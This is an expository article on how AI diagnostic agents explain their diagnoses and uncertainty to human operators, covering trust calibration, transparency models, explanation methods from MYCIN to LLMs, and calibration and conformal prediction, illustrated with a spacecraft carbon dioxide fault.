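# Explanations from AI agents to human operators in high-stakes diagnosis

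## The agent, the operator and the explanation

A diagnosing agent is an AI system that infers the cause of a fault or an illness from data and reports it to a person. That person, the operator, decides what to do with the diagnosis, and may be an astronaut, a physician or an engineer in a plant's control room. Because the agent is often unsure and sometimes wrong, many designers have it explain its diagnoses. Researchers have worked on such explanations since the 1970s. The most important test of an explanation is whether it helps operators accept right diagnoses and reject wrong ones. Increasing operators' trust in the agent is a different goal, and can do harm.

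Suppose a crew is on the way to Mars and the carbon dioxide reading in the cabin climbs past 3 mmHg, the limit for a one-hour average in NASA's technical brief *Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* (2023). The agent lists three possible causes. One bed of the scrubber, the machine that removes carbon dioxide from the air, may be full because a valve failed to switch the flow to a fresh bed. A fan may have stopped, so that exhaled air collects around the sensor while levels in the rest of the cabin are normal. Or the sensor may be faulty. Each cause calls for a different repair, and a crew member who spends an hour taking apart a healthy scrubber wastes that hour and may break the scrubber.

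On Mars missions, mission control cannot answer in time. *From Space to Street* (Vera, 2025) puts the delay at up to 20 minutes each way, with blackouts of up to two weeks, so a reply may come forty minutes after the question or not for days. When the Apollo 13 crew took refuge in the lunar module in April 1970, the carbon dioxide there rose to 14.9 mmHg. According to NASA, people on the ground worked out how to make the command module's filters usable and had the crew do it with plastic bags, duct tape and a suit hose, and the level fell to 1 mmHg. Delay takes away that kind of help, and it seems to hurt the controllers' own work too. *Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance* (2025) reports that, on one measure, controllers in a 21-day simulated mission completed every real-time task but only 16.7% of those with a 20-minute delay. The study was small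 and exploratory, but it supports the common-sense conclusion that the diagnosis has to come from on board. Engineers have already built agents to do this, including Daphne-AT, which Selva, Josan and colleagues designed to help astronauts detect, diagnose and resolve life-support faults (*Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*, 2022).

### Why diagnosis is uncertain

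Diagnosis means reasoning from signs back to their causes, which is hard because different causes can produce the same signs. On a spacecraft, a stuck valve and a bad sensor can produce the same carbon dioxide reading. Hard exercise can raise the reading too, since an exercising astronaut gives off about seven times as much carbon dioxide as one at ordinary work, according to a NASA brief. Headaches among the crew don't settle whether the air is bad, because the same brief also links headaches in flight to the shift of body fluids in weightlessness. Even a reading over the limit is less alarming than it sounds. *Carbon dioxide as a multisystem threat in long duration spaceflight* (Evans, 2025) gives 2.3 to 5.3 mmHg as the typical range on the International Space Station. An honest diagnosis is therefore a list of the causes not yet ruled out, usually ranked by probability. Physicians call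 this list a differential, and the term works equally well for spacecraft and industrial plants.

The data may be poor as well. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an American expert committee's report on people working with AI, lists missing data, unreliable sensors, conflicting sources, late readings and noise as the usual defects. Cabin sensors sit in fixed places and can miss a pocket of bad air. The agent may also face cases unlike any in its training data. An agent trained on years of space-station telemetry has no example of a fault peculiar to a new scrubber, and it may confidently attribute that fault to a cause that was in its training data.

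An operator should respond differently to uncertainty that more data would reduce and uncertainty that it would not. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard terms, epistemic for the first kind, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and aleatoric for the second, which comes from unpredictability in the system itself, as with a coin toss. Its example is a program that identifies military vehicles in photographs. A photograph that resembles the training images but lacks the details needed to tell one vehicle from another should produce high aleatoric uncertainty. A vehicle in a camouflage pattern absent from the training images should produce high epistemic uncertainty.

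Suppose a stuck valve and a stopped fan in the cabin produce identical telemetry. More of that telemetry will not distinguish them, but a hand-held sensor carried round the cabin might, because it provides a new kind of measurement. Uncertainty is therefore "irreducible" only given the signals the agent takes in. If instead the scrubber has a fault that was absent from the training data, the agent's probabilities are suspect, and the crew have reason to set the whole ranking aside.

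An agent's good record is not enough for an operator to judge a particular diagnosis. An agent's confidence is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the diagnoses it gives at 80% are correct. Calibration is measured over many cases together. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) points out that knowing an agent scored 99% in testing does not help a person determine whether the present case is the one in a hundred that the agent gets wrong, or whether it resembles the test cases at all.

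### Explanation and transparency

An explanation is what the agent tells the operator about why it reached a diagnosis. For example, "Scrubber valve stuck, probably" is only a diagnosis. The agent explains it by adding "because carbon dioxide at the bed's outlet has risen ever since the last switch was due."

Transparency is a broader concept than explanation. It is the extent to which the operator can see what the agent is doing, why, and how well it is likely to perform. The National Academies' committee divides it into display transparency, which is a live view of the system's actions, and explainability, which covers in retrospect the logic and factors behind an action or recommendation. The live view supports situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The committee states as its opinion that people short of time will decide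 mostly from the live display, and that explanations will mainly improve their understanding for the next occasion. When there is time to read, both can inform the decision. An operator probably has time to read a few lines when carbon dioxide is rising slowly, but may not during a cardiac arrest.

The vehicle example shows how an explanation could help an analyst judge a program's answer at the moment of decision. The program classifies a vehicle, and its explanation highlights the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy paints the same patterns on different vehicles, infers that the program may be mistaken, and discounts the answer. Tomsett and colleagues concede that the scenario is contrived, and it illustrates a hoped-for benefit rather than an observed one. They also warn that when a case lies far outside the training data, the explanation may be meaningless too, so an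 explanation without any statement of uncertainty can mislead.

### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on trust and reliance, distinguishes between the two, which people easily confuse. Trust is the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, what the operator does with the advice. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire and reliance by recording what people do, and the two do not always match. An operator may trust a machine but lack the time to engage it, or trust it fairly well but still work by hand because she trusts herself more.

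Lee and See define trust calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. Overtrust, which exceeds those capabilities, leads to misuse, while distrust, which falls short of them, leads to disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

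An operator's trust should match the agent's reliability both overall and on the case at hand. Besides the average level of trust, Lee and See consider resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in capability, and specificity, which is whether trust applies to a particular function or moment instead of to the machine as a whole. An operator can have the right level of trust over a year and still follow the agent on the one day it is wrong. Cancro and colleagues define trust calibration as something a person does case by case.

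Any single piece of advice ends in one of four ways.

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent is right** | Right diagnosis accepted | Under-reliance: right diagnosis thrown away |
| **Agent is wrong** | Over-reliance: wrong diagnosis acted on | Wrong diagnosis caught |

Greater trust moves people from the right-hand column to the left in both rows. Suppose an agent is right in 80 cases out of 100, and an operator who cannot tell its good advice from its bad follows it 70% of the time. She accepts 56 right diagnoses and rejects 24, and she accepts 14 wrong ones and rejects 6. If a persuasive explanation raises her acceptance rate to 90% without helping her tell good advice from bad, she rejects only 8 right diagnoses but accepts 18 wrong ones.

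That is an improvement if all errors count equally, because accepting this agent's diagnoses blindly produces fewer errors than rejecting them blindly. But if following a wrong diagnosis does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the operator is worse off than before. Blind acceptance also can't take her past the agent's own score of 80 correct diagnoses out of 100. To exceed that score, she has to reject wrong diagnoses more often than right ones. If she accepted 76 of the 80 right diagnoses, rejected 10 of the 20 wrong ones and found the true cause in those 10 cases, the pair would score 86. If she would score below 86 by herself, this is complementary performance, which means that the person and agent together do better than either alone.

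Lee and See's rule for designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." Providing an explanation does not automatically achieve this. According to the National Academies, explanations from automated systems tend to raise trust, at the risk of over-reliance, and can do so even when they give the person no meaningful new information.

### What makes a team high-stakes

A bad film recommendation wastes an evening. Cancro and colleagues contrast such cases with the Patriot missile system, whose operators trusted its course of action and shot down a Royal Air Force jet. In diagnosis, accepting a wrong answer is harmful, and so is rejecting a right one, which leaves the fault or disease uncorrected.

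An operator in an emergency has little time and nearly always has other tasks that compete for attention. Lee and See report that people whose only task was to monitor automation caught almost all of its failures. People who also had other tasks, and whose automation was highly reliable, caught fewer. The pattern held when researchers repeated the experiment with experienced pilots and infrequent faults.

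High-stakes teams also divide their roles, so an explanation that suits one member may be useless to another. One astronaut may read the agent's output while another opens the panel and a commander decides. Specialists on Earth may review all of it an hour later. In a hospital, one person may enter the data, a physician may sign and a nurse may act.

The worst problem for trust calibration is that operators often learn the correct diagnosis late or never. People ordinarily learn how far to trust a machine by watching it succeed and fail. A crew that frees the valve and restarts the fan at the same time will see the reading fall but never learn whether the valve or the fan was at fault. A physician who sends a patient home may not hear what happened next. Tomsett and colleagues describe a similar problem in military coalitions, where analysts may have to use a partner's AI services without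 having trained on them, and so have no chance to learn where they fail. If experience cannot teach operators when to doubt the agent, they have to rely more on what it reports about its reasons and its uncertainty.

### From printed rules to written reasons

People have wanted diagnostic programs to explain themselves for nearly as long as such programs have existed. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN to advise physicians on infections. It was an expert system, a program that reasons with if-then rules drawn from human experts. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by MYCIN's builders, explanation began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe added a RULE command that displayed, in the programming language LISP, the rule MYCIN was using. The group saw that physicians could use the same display if it were in English, so they wrote a translator. Randall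 Davis later turned RULE into WHY and added a HOW command.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which a physician types WHY in response to MYCIN's question about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The program prints what it has already established (the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen) and the rule it is trying. Under that rule, if the infection did not come from the hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. A second WHY displays the higher-level goal, which is to identify the organism. HOW displays the earlier steps that support what the program has established. For the organism's use of oxygen, the program cites another rule with its own weights, and for the gram stain it refers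 the physician to an answer she gave earlier.

These explanations were faithful, meaning that they reported what produced the diagnosis, because the program displayed the same rules it ran. The one gap was in how it explained its choice among the rules. It could read the rules themselves, but its builders had written that explanation by hand.

MYCIN's explanations were faithful to its reasoning but did not give physicians everything they needed. The system lacked what its builders called support knowledge, which is knowledge of the mechanism that makes a rule true. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues more generally that rules linking data to hypotheses compress an underlying model of disease, and that only this model can support them. Rereading a rule therefore does not help a physician who doubts it. MYCIN also did not keep track of the conversation, and its builders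 found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things depending on who asked them and when.

The builders gave understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion as their reasons for wanting explanations. They had reason to include the last two, because the 200 physicians they surveyed ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for an acceptable system. Their list doesn't include helping a physician catch the program's mistakes during a consultation, unless that counts as debugging, which was mainly a job for the people who maintained the rules.

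MYCIN put a weight on each rule, and a reader could still follow the chain of rules. Explanation is harder when a system combines many pieces of numerical evidence at once, because no single rule is the reason for the result. Strat and Lowrance (1989), in *Explaining Evidential Analyses*, wrote that systems using belief functions, which spread belief over sets of possible causes, had only rudimentary means of explaining their conclusions. Their remedy drew on sensitivity analysis, which varies an input and records how much the conclusion changes. This kind of explanation shows which evidence mattered instead of tracing a chain of steps.

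Deep learning did away with the rules. Instead, a program adjusts a very large number of internal values to fit examples. The National Academies' committee describes such models as black boxes, hard for people to understand and for machines to inspect. Researchers responded with post hoc explanations, which a separate method constructs for a model that nobody can read directly, for instance by highlighting the parts of an image that influenced the answer. Tomsett and colleagues warn that many of these explanations are difficult to validate and that some fail basic sanity checks. Some researchers conclude that high-stakes decisions should use only models a person can interpret directly. That would mean giving up neural networks, which do well on images, sensor streams and language, and diagnosis very often starts from such data.

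Large language models (LLMs), which learn from text, changed the form of explanation again. An LLM agent can produce a differential with a paragraph of reasons for each entry and take follow-up questions that MYCIN could not have handled. It writes in the vocabulary of the ward or the control room, which has risks as well as benefits. The National Academies' committee notes that people may trust a system that talks "like a pilot" as they would a pilot, whatever it says. The reasons are further output from the model, and nothing guarantees that they record the steps behind the diagnosis. They can be plausible, meaning that they convince a person, without being faithful to those steps. When a physician found a bad reason in MYCIN's printout, she had found a bad rule in the system. A bad reason from an LLM may be a flaw only in the explanation, and a good one may accompany a diagnosis that the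 model reached in some other way.

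## Finding out what each team member needs to know

Designers can work out what a diagnosing agent should report by starting from the operators' decisions rather than from what the agent can explain. For each decision that depends on the diagnosis, they write down who makes it, how long that person has, what she already knows, and what would change her mind.

In the carbon dioxide case, "deal with the alarm" is too vague to count as a decision. The commander has to decide whether to move the crew to another compartment and which repair to start. The crew member who opens the panel has to decide, at each step, whether what she finds fits the diagnosis. A specialist on Earth has to decide whether a correction is still worth sending, given the delay.

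Asking what would change a person's mind especially helps the designer decide what to leave out. Suppose the commander is about to order work on the scrubber, and someone holds a portable sensor beside the fixed one. A normal reading there means that the fixed sensor is faulty and the repair is pointless. A high reading, with normal readings elsewhere, suggests that the fan is at fault. That check belongs on the commander's screen. A month of data on the fan's motor current may interest her, but if no value in it would alter her order, it belongs somewhere else. Designers will probably get better answers by walking operators through simulated faults and stopping at each choice than by asking what they would like to see, because operators can easily answer "everything" to that question.

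The list should also cover what the operator does after she rejects a diagnosis. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, includes an outcome that a simple table of right and wrong advice leaves out, in which the agent is wrong, the operator overrides it, and her own correction is wrong too. A crew member who knows only that the valve diagnosis looks doubtful may take apart a working fan. She also needs to know the other possible causes and how to choose among them.

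### What the agent is doing, why, and what it expects

Chen and colleagues also proposed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which describes the information an agent should show. They based it on the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, which has three stages (perception, comprehension and projection), and included a level of information to support each.

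At level 1, the agent shows its current state, goals and proposed actions. In the cabin, these include the leading diagnosis, the causes not yet ruled out and the check it recommends. Level 2 adds the reasoning and the constraints behind the proposal, such as the rising reading at the bed's outlet. Level 3 adds what the agent expects to happen, how likely its proposal is to succeed, and how uncertain those projections are. For example, the agent might predict that the cabin reading will start to fall within twenty minutes of freeing the valve.

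Such a forecast lets the operator test the diagnosis. If the reading keeps climbing after the valve moves, she has grounds to doubt the diagnosis, even if she could never have judged the reasoning behind it.

Endsley describes situation awareness as building up through three stages, but the SAT levels are separate kinds of information, and an operator may not need them all. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, she may be able to decide from the proposed action and its projected outcome, without the reasons. Like Lee and See, they aim for appropriate trust, and they do not expect trust to rise with transparency.

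*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a later account of the model, adds information that flows from the person to the agent. In its example, an agent plans around three constraints, and the operator has intelligence reports that the agent lacks. Because the agent shows the constraints and not only the finished plan, she can see that one no longer matters and tell the agent to ignore it. Similarly, a crew member in a cabin might see "valve last serviced 90 days ago" among the agent's reasons and know that she replaced the valve yesterday.

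### What happens when designers add levels

The most relevant numbers come from a 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues, which the National Academies committee summarises. Participants worked with an agent that recommended plans, some of them wrong. When the display added the agent's reasoning to its basic information, correct use of the agent rose by 11% and correct rejection of its bad advice rose by 12%. Also showing uncertainty information raised correct use by only 2% more, but correct rejection by another 14%. So uncertainty information helped mainly by letting people catch the agent's mistakes, which is harder than accepting its good advice. Trust also rose, without an increase in workload.

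*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports a less clear result from an experiment with a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Participants watched for threats while keeping track of the robot through four versions of its display. They understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its actions better when the display showed actions, reasons and predictions than when it showed only actions and reasons. The differences were modest, with the display accounting for about 6% of the variation in comprehension and just under 10% of the variation in trust. Workload did not differ, and adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit. This may be because the researchers measured how well people understood the robot, whereas uncertainty may matter more when people have to decide whether to reject advice.

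The same account also describes work by Helldin and colleagues on an automated system for classifying targets, in which information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty improved people's classifications but slowed their decisions and increased their workload. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) cites some studies in which explanation or transparency lowered workload, some in which it raised workload, and some in which it made little difference. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a display can reduce the operator's work by saving her from hunting for a fact or increase it by giving her another paragraph to read.

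The evidence is also thin. DST Group, the research arm of Australia's defence department, counted only five studies that had varied the level of transparency. A 2022 review by Wickens and colleagues covered 15 studies and found good support for transparency overall. But the National Academies committee, which cites that review, found that the displays showed widely different information across studies, so nobody can yet say which items are worth displaying.

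### Stating only the differences

The levels help a designer decide what kinds of information to consider, but they don't account for what a particular operator already knows. An agent that recites its whole chain of reasoning will mostly repeat what a trained crew member learned years ago. Chakraborti and colleagues call such recitals soliloquies, and in 2017 they introduced an alternative called model reconciliation. A "model" here is a set of facts and rules. The agent has one model of the equipment and another that estimates what the operator believes, and it reports only the differences that matter.

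*On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2024) gives a version in formal logic, which is easy to follow using the cabin example. The agent's model contains three statements: the valve is stuck, a stuck valve fills the bed, and a stuck valve leaves the spare bed fresh. Its estimate of the crew member's model contains two: the valve is not stuck, and a stuck valve fills the bed. "The bed is full" follows from the agent's model but not from hers. The agent then follows these steps.

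1. It looks for conflicts between the two models and sets aside the smallest part of the operator's model that removes them. Here that is "the valve is not stuck".
2. It looks for the smallest set of its own statements that would make the diagnosis follow if she added them to what is left. It tests each candidate set by assuming that the diagnosis is false and checking for a contradiction.
3. It reports the statements to add and any of the operator's beliefs that conflict with them.

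If H is the operator's model and D is the diagnosis, the agent looks for a set A to add from its own model and a set R to remove from hers so that D follows from (H ∪ A) \ R. The resulting explanation is "the valve is stuck; you may be assuming that it switched". It omits the rule she already knows and the fact about the spare bed, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

The method usually assumes that the agent's model is correct, that the agent has a usable estimate of the operator's model, and that neither model is uncertain. The first assumption causes the most trouble in diagnosis. If the valve did switch but the agent's model is wrong about it, the method will produce a short, targeted argument for abandoning a true belief. The result can still help the operator see which fact to check if the display presents it as a disagreement instead of a correction: "No switch in the data at 14:00.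 Did anyone see the valve move?"

Vasileiou and colleagues relax the assumption that the operator's model is certain. They attach a weight to each statement in the model and assign a higher probability to situations that satisfy more of the heavily weighted statements. An explanation then has to make the diagnosis more probable in the operator's model. If the explanation conflicts with something she believes, it also has to name that belief, to make the explanation itself easier to accept.

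Their worked example also fits the cabin. Suppose the agent estimates that the crew member is fairly sure that the scrubber's status light is green and that a green light rules out a stuck valve. She has no view on whether the bed is full, so her model gives that a probability of 0.5. Telling her that the valve is stuck and that a stuck valve fills the bed would raise this probability to 1 if she accepted both statements. But her model gives the two statements together a probability of only 0.09, because she believes the green light rules out a stuck valve. If the agent adds that this rule fails here, the probability of the two statements rises to 0.5. Vasileiou and colleagues measure both improvements on a logarithmic scale, 1 for the diagnosis and 2.47 for the explanation's own credibility, and add them to score the explanation.

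This is an advance, since an agent can only guess at what a person believes. But the framework still assumes that the agent's own model is certain. An agent that gives a stuck valve a 62% probability does not fit, because its model does not logically entail the diagnosis. Vasileiou and colleagues also leave how an agent would learn the operator's beliefs to future work. Their experiments test the algorithms on benchmark problems, so they cannot show whether such explanations would help a crew judge diagnoses better.

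### Explaining when the advice comes as a surprise

Operators will learn to ignore an agent that explains every update. Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, in *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, therefore use the term justification for an explanation meant to persuade the person when advice differs from what she expects. Their agent uses the last recommendation the person received as its estimate of her plan, then compares that plan with its new recommendation in two ways. D is the difference between the reward the agent expects from its recommendation and the reward the person expects from her plan. T is the difference between the two courses of action, with nearby steps counting for more. The value of a justification is the largest of αD, βT and γD + κT, where the Greek letters are weights that the designer tunes. The agent gives the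 justification only if its value exceeds the penalty for interrupting.

In the cabin, a change in diagnosis from "sensor fault" to "stuck valve" would justify an interruption, especially if someone has already begun to remove the sensor. The agent would not need to interrupt anyone because the probability of a stuck valve had fallen from 62% to 58%, if the next step was still the same.

Luebbers and colleagues tested the timing of justifications with ten graduate students, who watched recordings of a treasure hunt in which drones advised a player. The students rated how useful the justifications were from 1 to 5. Justifying every turn averaged 2.34, every fourth turn 2.74, and at moments of mismatch 4.16. The last two schedules had five justifications each, so timing affected the ratings, not just the number of justifications. The ratings are weak evidence about performance because they are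 the opinions of ten people in related fields who were not playing the game.

In a larger experiment, 91 people played the game online. Some saw justifications that predicted results, such as how many treasures the new path should yield compared with the old one. Others saw the evidence, as probabilities on the map, and others saw no justification. People who saw predicted results followed 83% of the drones' recommendations, compared with 73% for those who saw evidence and 71% for those who saw no justification. They also found more treasure, with an average of 8.9 items against 7.4 and 6.3. But they rated the system less trustworthy than people who saw evidence did, at 4.1 against 5.0 on a seven-point scale. Workload ratings did not differ significantly.

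People relied most on the justifications associated with lower trust. The extra reliance helped because the drones gave good advice, but Luebbers and colleagues warn that the same persuasive style would probably have made people do worse with a less competent agent. They recommend showing evidence when the agent is weak or the person is expert. Evidence slowed people down, though. When a justification appeared, they took 2.9 seconds a move if it gave evidence and 1.7 seconds if it gave predicted results.

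Timing explanations by mismatch also fails when the agent and the operator reach the same wrong diagnosis, because there is no mismatch to prompt an explanation. A diagnosing agent needs another trigger for these cases, such as a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

### Explanations for different roles

Work at Delft University of Technology has begun to test whether it helps to fit explanations to people's roles in the team.

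Kap (2022), in *The Influence of Adapting an Agent’s Explanation Style to a Human Team*, first used a questionnaire to find which explanation styles people ranked best in the main situations of a simulated search and rescue. Then 46 participants each worked with a robot as its team leader. The robot used the styles that suited a leader for one group and random styles for the other. Leaders who received adapted explanations trusted the robot more, found it easier to understand and were more satisfied. However, random styles are a weak comparison, because a robot that keeps changing its style is confusing in itself. Kap could not conclude that adapted explanations improved leaders' performance or situation awareness. The study therefore supports adapting explanations to please the leader, but gives no evidence yet that doing so improves the leader's decisions.

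Verhagen (2026) argues in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* that what people need to know depends on how autonomous the agent is and how much people and agent depend on each other's actions. In simulations, he found initial evidence that people calibrate their trust more accurately when they act jointly with the agent. If that holds for diagnosis, the crew member at the panel has an advantage, because she tests the agent's claims against the hardware as she works. The commander and the specialist on Earth can't do this, so they need a clearer record of where the agent has been right and wrong. Verhagen also found signs that people take on more moral responsibility when an agent explains the possible consequences of a decision, which is a reason to show them to whoever gives the order.

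### Fitting the detail to the time available

One objection to listing needs is that every item seems worth showing, and a person under time pressure who is shown all of them may read none. Sanneman and colleagues make this point about explanations in general.

The usual answer is to show the detail in layers, with a few items always visible and the rest available when the operator has time or doubts. Sanneman and colleagues offer a way to build the top layer by grouping details into coarser categories. The method maximises I(Y;Z) − βI(X;Z), where X is the full detail, Z the simplified version and Y what the person needs to predict. I(Y;Z) measures how much Z reveals about Y, and I(X;Z) measures how much detail Z retains. Raising β gives a simpler explanation. In their experiments, which were about agents' goals rather than diagnoses, workload was higher with more complex explanations, and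 understanding was poorer with explanations that lost more information.

One weakness of layered explanations is that an operator who suspects nothing will not ask for more detail. The top layer therefore has to include whatever would make her suspicious. In diagnosis, that is the strongest rival cause and the evidence against the leading one. The National Academies committee considers it an open question whether detail should appear continuously, in sequence or on demand.

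The table below applies the procedure to the cabin. Its entries are a designer's first draft, which crews are meant to correct as they work through simulated faults, including some where the agent is wrong.

| | Commander | Crew member at the panel | Specialist on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to move the crew; which repair to start | Whether to continue after each step | Whether to send a correction |
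| Time available | A few minutes | Under a minute per step | An hour or more, with up to 20 minutes' delay each way |
| Already knows | Crew activity, other alarms, spare parts | Panel layout, recent maintenance | Scrubber design and fault history, but not what the crew has done since the last message |
| Would change their mind | A normal portable reading beside the fixed sensor | A valve that moves freely | A match with an earlier fault that is missing from the agent's list |
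| What the agent is doing | Leading cause, its rivals and the next check | The suspect part and the current step | Full differential, with the time of each change |
| Why | Best evidence for the leading cause and best evidence against it | The reading that points to this part | Every input, including missing and late data |
| What it expects, and how surely | Probability of each cause; time until the air becomes a danger | What the reading should do after the repair, and by when | Past forecasts beside actual readings; any sign that the case is unlike the training data |
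| When to interrupt | The leading cause or the recommended repair changes | The next step differs from the one she has begun, or a forecast fails | Never; flag changes in the next data package |
| On request | Evidence for each rival cause | Diagrams and the reason for each step | Raw telemetry and the agent's log |

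## Working out and stating how sure the agent is

An agent can show a probability for each cause on a commander's screen only if it has a sound way to calculate those probabilities. If the list of causes is short and their signs are well understood, it can use Bayes' rule. It starts with how common each cause is (the prior), multiplies by how often that cause produces each sign the crew can see, and rescales the results to add up to 100% (the posteriors).

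Suppose maintenance records show that 30% of faults in this part of the cabin are saturated (full) scrubber beds, 20% are failed fans and 50% are drifting sensors. The crew see two signs, a high carbon dioxide reading and normal airflow. A drifting sensor reads high only 60% of the time, because it can also drift low. A failed fan rarely leaves the airflow normal.

| Cause | Prior | Chance of a high reading | Chance of normal airflow | Product | Posterior |
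|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated bed | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.243 | 46% |
| Fan failure | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.018 | 3% |
| Sensor drift | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.270 | 51% |

The products add up to 0.531, and dividing each one by that total gives the last column. The high reading alone would have left the fan at 24%, so the airflow is the main reason for ruling it out.

An agent that named only its top diagnosis would report sensor drift, and the crew would probably recalibrate the sensor and leave the bed alone. That would be a mistake if a saturated bed is dangerous enough. Suppose replacing the bed carries a loss of 1 unit, whatever the true cause, and leaving a saturated bed in place carries a loss of 9. If the probability of a saturated bed is p, the expected loss from leaving it is 9p, so replacement is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. At 46%, the expected loss from leaving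 the bed is about 4.1, so the crew should replace it even though drift is more likely.

The decision is also much less sensitive to the priors than the ranking is. If the fan and the sensor kept their relative shares, the prior for a saturated bed would have to fall from 30% to below 6% before leaving it became the better choice. This is more useful for a commander to know than whether the posterior is 46% or 43%.

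The calculation assumes that the signs are independent given the cause. Suppose a second sensor that shares its electronics with the first also reads high. If the agent counts this as independent evidence, the probability of a saturated bed rises to 55% and that of drift falls to 41%, which reverses the ranking even though the second reading adds no information. The calculation also assumes that the cause is one of the three listed. The posteriors would add up to 100% even if the true fault were missing from the list.

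A percentage also does not show how much evidence it is based on. An estimate of 46% from 500 recorded faults looks the same on a screen as one from five. Tomsett and colleagues see promise in evidential learning, in which a model outputs an amount of evidence for each cause instead of a bare probability. When there is little evidence, the spread of possible probabilities is wide, so the operator can see that the percentages are poorly known.

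### Checking the percentages against the record

To find out whether an agent's confidence is calibrated, evaluators sort its past diagnoses into bins by stated confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share that proved right. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE), for which Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, give this formula:

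ECE = Σ (Bₘ / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of diagnoses, Bₘ is the number in bin m, acc is the share of that bin that was right, and conf is its average stated confidence. Suppose an agent gives 100 diagnoses at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first bin and zero in the second. Each bin holds half the cases, so the error is 0.10.

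A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that the stated confidence is useful. This agent was right 130 times out of 200. If it had stated 65% every time, its calibration error would have been zero, but the operator would not have known which diagnoses to doubt. Evaluators therefore also measure discrimination, usually by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the chance that the agent stated higher confidence in a randomly chosen right diagnosis than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and the agent's actual AUC is only 0.55.

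Engineers can often improve calibration after training. One method, temperature scaling, rescales all of a model's raw scores by the same factor. According to *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (2026), it achieves good calibration with little computation but does not improve discrimination. It might lower the example agent's stated confidence from 90% towards 70%, but it could not pick out the 30 wrong diagnoses in that group.

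### Reporting a set of causes

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible causes instead of a single diagnosis. The set is built to include the true cause at a rate the designer picks in advance, such as 90%.

1. The designer collects past faults with known causes that the agent did not see in training, say 99 of them.
2. For each fault, the agent's score is 1 minus the probability it gave to the true cause, so a high score means a bad miss.
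3. The designer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position 0.9 × (99 + 1), which is the 90th. This score is the threshold.
4. For a new fault, the agent reports every cause for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than the threshold.

If the 90th score is 0.60, the agent reports every cause with a probability of at least 40%. In the cabin, it reports sensor drift and the saturated bed but not the fan.

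The method works because, if the new fault comes from the same mix of circumstances as the old ones, the score of its true cause is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore falls within the first 90 places at least 90% of the time, however poor the model that produced the probabilities, although a poor model produces larger sets.

The guarantee holds on average over many faults, but an operator can easily misread it as a promise about the fault in front of her. Suppose 90% of faults are of common kinds, and the set contains the true cause for 95% of those but only 45% of the rare ones. Overall coverage is still 90%, even though the rare faults may well be the dangerous ones. A designer can set a separate threshold for each kind of fault, but only with enough records of each. With fewer than nine past cases of a kind, no threshold guarantees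 90% coverage, so the agent has to list every cause. A new scrubber design also breaks the guarantee's assumption that new faults resemble old ones.

Prediction sets don't account for costs either. If the probability of a saturated bed were 30%, a 40% cutoff would exclude it from the set, even though replacing the bed is worth the cost at any probability above 11%. When missing a cause would be very expensive, the cutoff for that cause should be based on the costs.

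### How sure is a language model?

An LLM that writes its diagnosis in free text usually has no table of priors to multiply, so the easiest way to get a confidence score from it is to ask for one. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) considers stated confidence the most practical method because it needs no access to the model's internals and people can read the result, but describes the scores as poorly calibrated without further training.

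Boie and colleagues gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions, then asked each model to rate its confidence in its answers from 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest calibration error, at 0.060, followed by GPT-5 at 0.063. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate, at 90.4%, but ranked fifth for calibration because it was overconfident. Averaged over the models, the error varied by subject, from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, so a single figure for "medicine" would hide a threefold difference. Boie and colleagues go too far when they equate an error of 0.10 with at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten, because underconfidence also adds to the error.

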